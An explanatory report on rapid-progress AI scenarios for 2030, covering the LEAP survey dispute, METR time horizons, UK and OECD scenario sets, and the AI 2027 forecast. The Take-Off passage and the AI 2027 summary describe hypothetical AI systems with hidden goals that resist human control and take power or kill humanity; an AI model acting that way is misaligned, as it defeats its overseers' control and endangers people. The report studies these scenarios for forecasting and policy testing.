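# Rapid-progress scenarios for AI by 2030: how they are built and how they have fared

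## What a rapid-progress scenario claims, and the measures it uses

A rapid-progress scenario describes a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) matches or surpasses the best human workers in most fields by about 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) presented one version to economists, AI company staff and experienced forecasters, in which AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or even days. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for policymakers. In the fastest of its five scenarios, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

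### Capability, adoption and economic effect

Arguments about 2030 often fail to separate claims about capability, adoption and economic effect. Capability is what AI systems can do when given a task. Adoption is how widely people and firms use these systems, and how much they let them do unsupervised. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, jobs and wages. Suppose a company releases a system that prepares accounts as well as any accountant. The capability exists at release, but if auditors, insurers and regulators take four years to accept the system's work, adoption is delayed by that long. If accountants then spend the freed hours on advice that clients will pay for, employment in the profession may hardly change.

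Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could delay real use. They counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, which excludes an impressive demonstration that costs ten times a salary. When GO-Science revised its scenarios, it went further and separated job losses from adoption, giving them their own axis so that users do not confuse how widely firms use AI with its effect on employment.

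In the survey by Karger and colleagues, differences over the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. If the rapid scenario came true, the economists surveyed would expect US output to grow by 3.5% a year, a large shift but one with a precedent in the years after the Second World War.

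### Scenarios, forecasts and dates

A scenario describes one possible course of events. A forecast gives the probability of an event, or the date by which the forecaster expects it. GO-Science calls its scenarios tools for testing policy, "not predictions", and attaches no likelihoods to them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known rapid-progress scenario, is harder to classify. It tells a detailed story of AI systems taking over AI research and presents it as one of many possible futures, but its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

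In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to work through, even when a particular one is unlikely. A story with twenty details, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has about a 12% chance of being right throughout. A reader who finds a wrong detail has therefore learned little about whether AI will match top experts by 2030.

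A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing assuming another happens, and readers easily forget the assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. One wave asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that does most cognitive work as well as people, though definitions differ. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

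If one person held these views, their overall chance of AGI would be 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% of 75%), reaching 50% somewhere between those years. It would therefore be wrong to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050".

Even an unconditional forecast has more than one "expected" year. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median year is the one by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some AI milestone:

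| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 15% | 23% |
| 2029 | 11% | 34% |
| 2030 | 8% | 42% |
| 2031 | 6% | 48% |
| 2032 | 5% | 53% |
| 2033–2040 | 22% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 13% | 88% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | 100% |

The modal year is 2028, because no other year has as much as 15%. The median is 2032, the year the running total passes 50%. It falls four years after the mode because the distribution has a long tail of late dates and cannot include dates before the present. This forecaster can therefore call 2028 the most likely year while giving the milestone less than a one-in-four chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

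In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, nevertheless compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of two to three years that looks like nearly four when measured from the 2027 in the scenario's title. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their medians forward by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

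### How high the bar stands

Performing "as well as people" can mean matching the average worker, a strong professional or the best expert. It can apply to most tasks or nearly all of them, and to desk work alone or also to physical work in kitchens and factories. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work. The definitions below all appear in discussions of 2030.

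| Definition | Whom AI must match or beat | At what work |
|---|---|---|
| Middle trajectory, GO-Science | Most humans | Most cognitive tasks |
| AGI in the LEAP survey, Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
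| Rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues | Humans, and in some jobs all of them | Most cognitive and physical tasks |

Small differences in the wording of these definitions can shift a date by years. An AI can meet a definition that requires "most" occupations while falling short in a few, but if the definition requires "every" occupation, the date depends on the one AI masters last. Including physical work can also delay the date. A system that beats all experts at desk work would count as TED-AI on the day of its release, but it would not fulfill the rapid scenario, which also requires robots.

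Cost limits differ too. The LEAP definition allows an AI to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, whereas the rapid scenario requires it to cost no more than that labour. Definitions can also vary within one document. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the bar at the 90th percentile in its main text and at "top human performance" in a footnote, and the footnote's bar is much harder to reach.

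Some milestones are defined by what a company would choose rather than by a comparison of skill. Kokotajlo and colleagues define an automated coder as existing once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point while its engineers still did some things that no AI could, as long as the AI's share of the work was worth more than theirs. A harder milestone of the same kind, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both milestones matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds it up further.

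### The time horizon

To say how far AI is from any of these thresholds, forecasters most often cite the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

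METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes a working day. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can from the same instructions that the AI gets. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a single slow worker. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean would be two hours (the square root of one times four).

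Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current collection have an expert's estimate instead of a measured human time. Measured times are least common among the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released the collection, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The AI then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Plotted against task length, the success rate usually falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to this decline, with length on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives an equation that one can rearrange as:

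p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Each AI has two fitted values: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. These are the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable, with less weight given to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

Suppose an AI has h = 4 hours and β = 1. On a four-hour task, t/h is 1, so p is 1/2. On a one-hour task, t/h is 1/4, so p is 1/1.25, or 80%. The 50% horizon is therefore four hours and the 80% horizon is one hour. The same curve gives 94% for a fifteen-minute task and 33% for an eight-hour task. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). With a flatter curve, where β = 0.8, the 50% horizon is still four hours but the 80% horizon is about 42 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times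 shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

Both figures come from one curve, so they are not separate measurements. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that doing better on harder tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, because the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit its top and bottom separately.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though many readers take it to mean how long the AI can work alone. On tasks it completes, an AI is typically several times faster than a person, according to METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chances on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and when METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model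 always solved around a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is someone new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and an employee who knows the code would often finish sooner. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

Forecasters care most about the doubling time, which is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated it at four months. Going from a horizon of four hours to a working month of 167 hours takes between five and six doublings. That would take a little over three years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and less than two years if it doubles every four.

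### The capability index, effective compute and uplift

The time horizon covers a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, covers a much wider range by combining many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between capability and difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if each shares tests with a third. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, notes. Ten points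 is therefore half the distance between those two models, and a score of 165 is not "10% better" than 150. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine many benchmarks because it gives up a unit, such as human hours, that a layperson could interpret. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has an internal version of the index called AECI.

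Effective compute measures what goes into a model by combining training compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kokotajlo and colleagues give 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 67 times as much. Developers also find better algorithms, which get the same performance from fewer operations. If a new method needs only a third of the operations, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with that method counts as 3 × 10²⁶ in terms of the old one. The two factors multiply, so four times the training compute and three times the efficiency make twelve times the effective compute. Researchers can count operations, but they have to infer the efficiency factor, for example from how much compute models of different dates needed to reach the same capability.

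Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work; an uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast. The figure depends heavily on which work is counted. If AI makes coding five times faster and coding takes up half of a project, the whole project still takes 60% of its former time, an uplift of about 1.7. Making coding instantaneous would raise that only to 2. A long time horizon does not translate directly into uplift either. METR notes that researchers would need much richer data than a list of passes and fails to convert one to the other, including how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code by hand.

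## Scenarios built by expert panels and governments

The rapid scenario that Karger and colleagues gave to economists first appeared in LEAP's first survey wave, in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes what AI can do at the end of 2030 under three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Most LEAP questions concern a single quantity, such as a benchmark score or AI's share of electricity use. The scenarios were meant to capture general progress in one question, but critics soon found the answers hard to interpret.

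### LEAP's panel and its three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The scenarios cover only AI capability, under the same rules on cost and reliability that Karger and colleagues later used. The list below describes them by field.

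| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances, for example in solar cells | Automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No freelance engineer can outperform AI |
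| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints | A company could replace nearly all its staff | No human agent can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize standard |
| Music | A song as good as a major label's release | A song as good as the labels' best | An album fit for the Grammy Album of the Year |
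| Office work | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Operational projects lasting several days | Running a publishing company or film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |
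| Factory robots | Repetitive tasks that need precision but little adaptability | Switch between tasks without much reprogramming | The full range of tasks, including those that need the most dexterity |

Progress could easily be uneven across these fields. Murphy and colleagues told respondents to allow for that and to pick the scenario that fitted best overall. If AI beat every expert at desk work in 2030 while robots still struggled with dishwashers, the rapid scenario would not be fully met, but it might still be the closest of the three.

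### The question behind the 23%

LEAP asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, "as best matching the general level of AI progress", rather than asking directly how likely each scenario was. The institute plans to put that choice to the panel in December 2030, or to a similar panel if LEAP is no longer available. Because nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid", the institute can instead score the predictions against the panel's votes.

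The average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement omitted the closest-match wording and gave a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer.

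The question described the voting panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy experts, but the institute's published counts work out at 22%, 20%, 22% and 35%. The discrepancy probably matters little, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the groups' forecasts.

### Bouchard's objections and the institute's replies

Yarrow Bouchard raised three problems with the survey in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One, she argued, is that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, since it has AI doing much of the work of programmers, personal assistants and customer service staff. As evidence that this is a high bar, she cited the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median date for a reliable, general household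 robot was mid-2032.

Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that others thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Which view is right depends on the field. For software, GO-Science cites a METR time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026, longer than the eight-hour jobs in the slow scenario. METR's tasks are not a sample of freelance jobs, but the slow scenario still looks easy to meet in software. Bouchard's argument is stronger for robots, though the Metaculus question sets a stricter test than the slow scenario, which requires only slow robots that work in some homes with occasional help.

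Bouchard's second objection was that respondents could not choose "none of these". Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose "slow", even though that scenario described considerable progress. She worried that this would lead respondents to treat the slow scenario as the least that could happen. She would have made the lowest scenario one with little or no progress.

Murphy answered that "best matching" already covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that other LEAP questions allow for very low impact. The institute had also tested a version that asked about current capabilities, but a longer survey can make answers worse. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them could not have thought it a very high bar. Bouchard replied that a high figure would have supported the same argument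 just as well, because one could then say that respondents had seen past the framing. Measuring how much the wording mattered would require putting a second version of the question to a comparable group.

Wording has strongly affected the results of similar surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for very powerful AI was 2047 when the question referred to "tasks" and 2116 when it referred to "occupations". Murphy accepted that framing matters but disputed that the two questions mean the same thing. He also agreed to add "best matching" to how the paper presented its results.

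The third and most damaging objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance but expects some panelists to choose "rapid" even if it does not happen. The respondent's best answer to LEAP's question could then be about 35%, because that answer averages the vote shares expected with and without rapid progress. Under a different scoring rule, the same person should answer 20%.

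One can also work backwards from the 23% to the beliefs that might lie behind it. The voting patterns in this table are invented.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress that yields a predicted share of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 45% | 5% | 45% |

The published figure equals the probability in the first row, where the panel is unanimous and always right. In the second row, a respondent who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely still predicts 23%, because a fifth of the panel would choose "rapid" regardless of what happens.

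Few respondents probably did this arithmetic. David Mathers, who works at the institute and took the survey as a forecaster, admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He largely withdrew his earlier advice that Bouchard should change her mind because of the result. The original description may have been roughly right for any respondents who simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, but nobody knows how many did so.

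Ezra Karger, who also co-wrote the report, defended asking about the panel's votes. He argued that even a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can usefully predict what colleagues will say, and that researchers can reward accurate predictions. He also said the problem did not greatly affect the report's findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand but replied that one number cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. A better survey would ask directly for the probability of each scenario and add a separate question about the votes, which the institute could score.

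By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. This figure is neither the share of experts who expect rapid progress nor the probability that AI will surpass top human workers by 2030, but it does suggest that the panel takes that possibility seriously. As Mathers pointed out, someone who expects about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" probably thinks AI will at least come near the top of the moderate range.

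### What the panel said about AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly for dates in LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

Combining the experts' figures gives an overall chance of AGI by 2039 of about 20% (25% of 80%). This is hard to reconcile with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, which also requires very capable robots and sets a stricter limit on AI's cost. The comparison is rough because the 20% is the product of the medians of two separate answers, while the 23% is an average that a few high answers can raise. Being the "best match" is also an easier test than meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat strong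 professionals in every desk occupation. Even so, the AGI dates are a further reason not to read the 23% as a probability.

The institute also asked in this wave when the rapid scenario would arrive, but its summary of the results gives no date. Expectations of AI's impact had risen since the first wave. LEAP twice asked how large that impact will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. The 23% dates from 2025, before that rise. Even the newer forecasts may prove too low, since one model's 80% time horizon had come within about 20 minutes of the median expert's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed.

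### What economists expect if progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues used the LEAP scenarios to study how much of the disagreement about AI and the economy comes from beliefs about AI itself. They asked people to forecast the economy both with and without assuming a particular scenario.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 AI policy researchers, about 2.5% of those invited. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made the labour-force forecasts noticeably more extreme.

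Each respondent divided 100% among the three scenarios, according to how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each one the best match in 2030. On average, economists gave 14% to rapid, 47% to moderate and 39% to slow. Superforecasters gave rapid 13%, and the public gave it 18%. Because respondents assigned probabilities, the 14% is closer to a real probability than LEAP's 23%, although it still refers to the best match among three options. The wording and the choice of respondents may explain part of the gap between the two figures. The gap does not show that economists are unusually sceptical, since Murphy and colleagues found little difference between economists and other experts.

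Respondents then forecast annual growth in US output, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming the rapid one. These are the medians:

| Group | 2025–2029, no assumption | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, no assumption | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
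| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2045–2049 are more useful because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so growth in 2025–2029 would come before much of its effect. By the late 2040s, such AI would have existed for at least fifteen years, and the median economist still expects it to add only one percentage point to annual growth. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with a little over 13 at the 5.3% that AI company staff and policy researchers expect.

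The economists were very uncertain about growth under rapid progress. Their typical range for the late 2040s was 1% to 7% a year, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below that range and the same chance above it. Some of the AI experts forecast more than 10%.

If the rapid scenario comes true, economists expect the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists also expect the wealthiest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by then.

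These are large changes, but many people would expect more from AI that can do years of research in days. To explain the forecasts they made without assuming a scenario, economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies, which often took decades to affect the whole economy. If the same factors also limit the effects of much more capable AI, a forecaster can consistently expect both rapid progress in AI and modest growth.

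### How the OECD and the UK government build scenarios

Governments have used scenarios mainly to test policies against several possible futures. In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem-solving, creativity and handling physical objects. Each ability has five levels, and the top one corresponds to human performance. In the fastest scenario, AI matches or surpasses people across most of these abilities. The OECD presents all four scenarios as plausible and does not assign them probabilities.

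The GO-Science scenarios differ in much more than AI capability. GO-Science wrote the first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, who identified five major uncertainties and two contrasting outcomes for each, giving 32 possible combinations. The team removed combinations that were inconsistent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote all the scenarios and added one with new themes, *Augmented Growth*. It also separated job displacement from adoption, so there are now six uncertainties: capability, access to AI models, security, adoption, job displacement and international cooperation. GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

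The five scenarios follow three paths for AI capability:

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Adoption | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wide use, but with limited autonomy | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Significant use, much of it of cheap models that anyone can download | Considerable losses |
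| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | People remain involved in most tasks | Some losses and many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Rapid, with AI doing most tasks without people | A large share of office workers lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Hurried by competition between countries | Widespread losses |

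The additional uncertainties are useful because a scenario set that varied only capability could not distinguish the outcomes in *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*. AI reaches the same general level in both, but employment turns out very differently because organisations give it different amounts of independence.

*Take-Off*, the fastest case, assumes that decades of scientific advances take place within years. It also assumes that the United States controls access to the leading systems, China is close behind, and their rivalry pushes safety aside. In the scenario, AI systems have acquired hidden goals during training, including resisting human control, and hold significant power over critical systems. Like the other scenarios, it assumes that the UK government does nothing in response, so that officials can use it to test the effects of a policy. GO-Science does not estimate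 how likely any of this is.

The UK set has the same gap at the slow end that Bouchard found in LEAP. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code. This cannot distort a survey result, because GO-Science does not ask anyone to vote, but a department could test a policy against all five scenarios without considering what would happen if AI stopped improving in 2026. The OECD's stalled scenario covers that case.

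The UK set also lacks a scenario in which AI outperforms experts but firms adopt it slowly. GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could limit adoption and job losses even if AI is highly capable. In its fastest scenario, however, rapid progress in capability comes with hurried adoption, substantial growth and widespread job losses.

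## The case that AI will automate AI research before 2030

Forecasters who think something like GO-Science's *Take-Off* scenario could happen before 2030 expect it to come from AI improving itself. In their account, AI companies automate coding first and then the rest of AI research. Research then speeds up and soon produces systems that outperform top experts at all desk work.

### From coding to all desk work

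Coding would be the first part of AI research to be automated, because AI companies concentrate on it and AI is already good at it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that coding agents had improved faster in the previous few months than they had expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

A company that no longer needs human coders can turn an idea into a running experiment much faster. It still needs people to set the research direction, choose experiments and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project calls these skills "research taste" in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Once AI also matches the taste of the best human researcher, the company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and no longer needs human researchers either.

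Kokotajlo takes two weaknesses of current AI systems seriously: they do not keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data. He thinks companies could plausibly automate nearly all AI research without fixing either. The automated researchers could then find methods that fix these weaknesses, and automation of the work that depends on those methods would follow.

But experiments also need chips, and a company's automated researchers would have to share what it owns, however many of them there were. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that smarter researchers would use the same chips more efficiently. They estimate that about half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if compute stood still and algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would still be five times as fast.

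That arithmetic depends on algorithms improving ten times as fast without a matching increase in experiments. Even Scott Alexander, who turned *AI 2027* into readable prose, is unsure about this. In his blog post *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he writes that nobody knows how progress behaves when there is far more talent than compute, and that self-improvement "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical".

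### Who expects this, and how soon

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predict that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mainly because of AI. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they want one because they believe companies are not on track to make such systems safe. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

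Paul Christiano, who earlier wrote a well-known argument that the transition to very powerful AI would be gradual, has reached a similar view. He co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he speaks only for himself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down, citing METR's estimate and AI's recent performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science.

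A one-in-three chance also means Christiano thinks superintelligence will probably take longer than a year. In his lectures on the risk of an AI takeover, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that no model can quantify that risk and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

Some people who take the argument seriously expect a later date. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. In June 2026, before METR's estimate, Alexander put the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. He gave only a 50% chance that such AI would be doing even half of those jobs within another ten years.

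Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who don't know each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle whose premises are still hotly contested. Several of its members changed their minds because of the same METR report, in which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

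### How *AI 2027* tells the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would follow until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They finished the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

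The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. Late that year OpenBrain is building the largest datacentres in the world, and its next model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 200 times as much as GPT-4. Coding automation takes hold in early 2026, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The story has two endings. AI kills humanity in one, and leaves a small group of technology executives and US officials with most of the power in the other.

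The AI Futures Project describes the path from coding to superintelligence with the milestones below. The first is from the original forecast, and the others are in the project's later wording.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the output of an AI company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, with the research taste of the best human |
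| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates that person from its median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

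Separate forecasts supported the story. A compute forecast covered the resources available for training and research, a timelines forecast estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, and a takeoff forecast covered the path from there to superintelligence.

The takeoff forecast assigns a research speed-up to each milestone. For each step between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortens that time according to how much AI is helping. If a step would take people six years and AI made research 12 times as fast throughout, the step would take six months. The speed-up also grows along the way, with each doubling taking about 70% as long as the one before. If going from 2 to 4 times as fast took six months, going from 4 to 8 would take about four months, and going from 8 to 16 about three.

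These speed-ups apply to research on algorithms and software. Overall progress also depends on compute, so it accelerates less. Lifland and colleagues later estimated that AI makes overall progress in the story about 1.7 times as fast by around April 2027.

The team did not take the story's dates directly from its models. One version of the timelines model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and another gave September 2028, while Lifland's median was 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. The team kept 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely.

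### How the shape of the curve moves the date

The simpler of the two timelines models extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need at an 80% success rate and extended the trend to that point. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola chose six weeks. Each gave about a 40% probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

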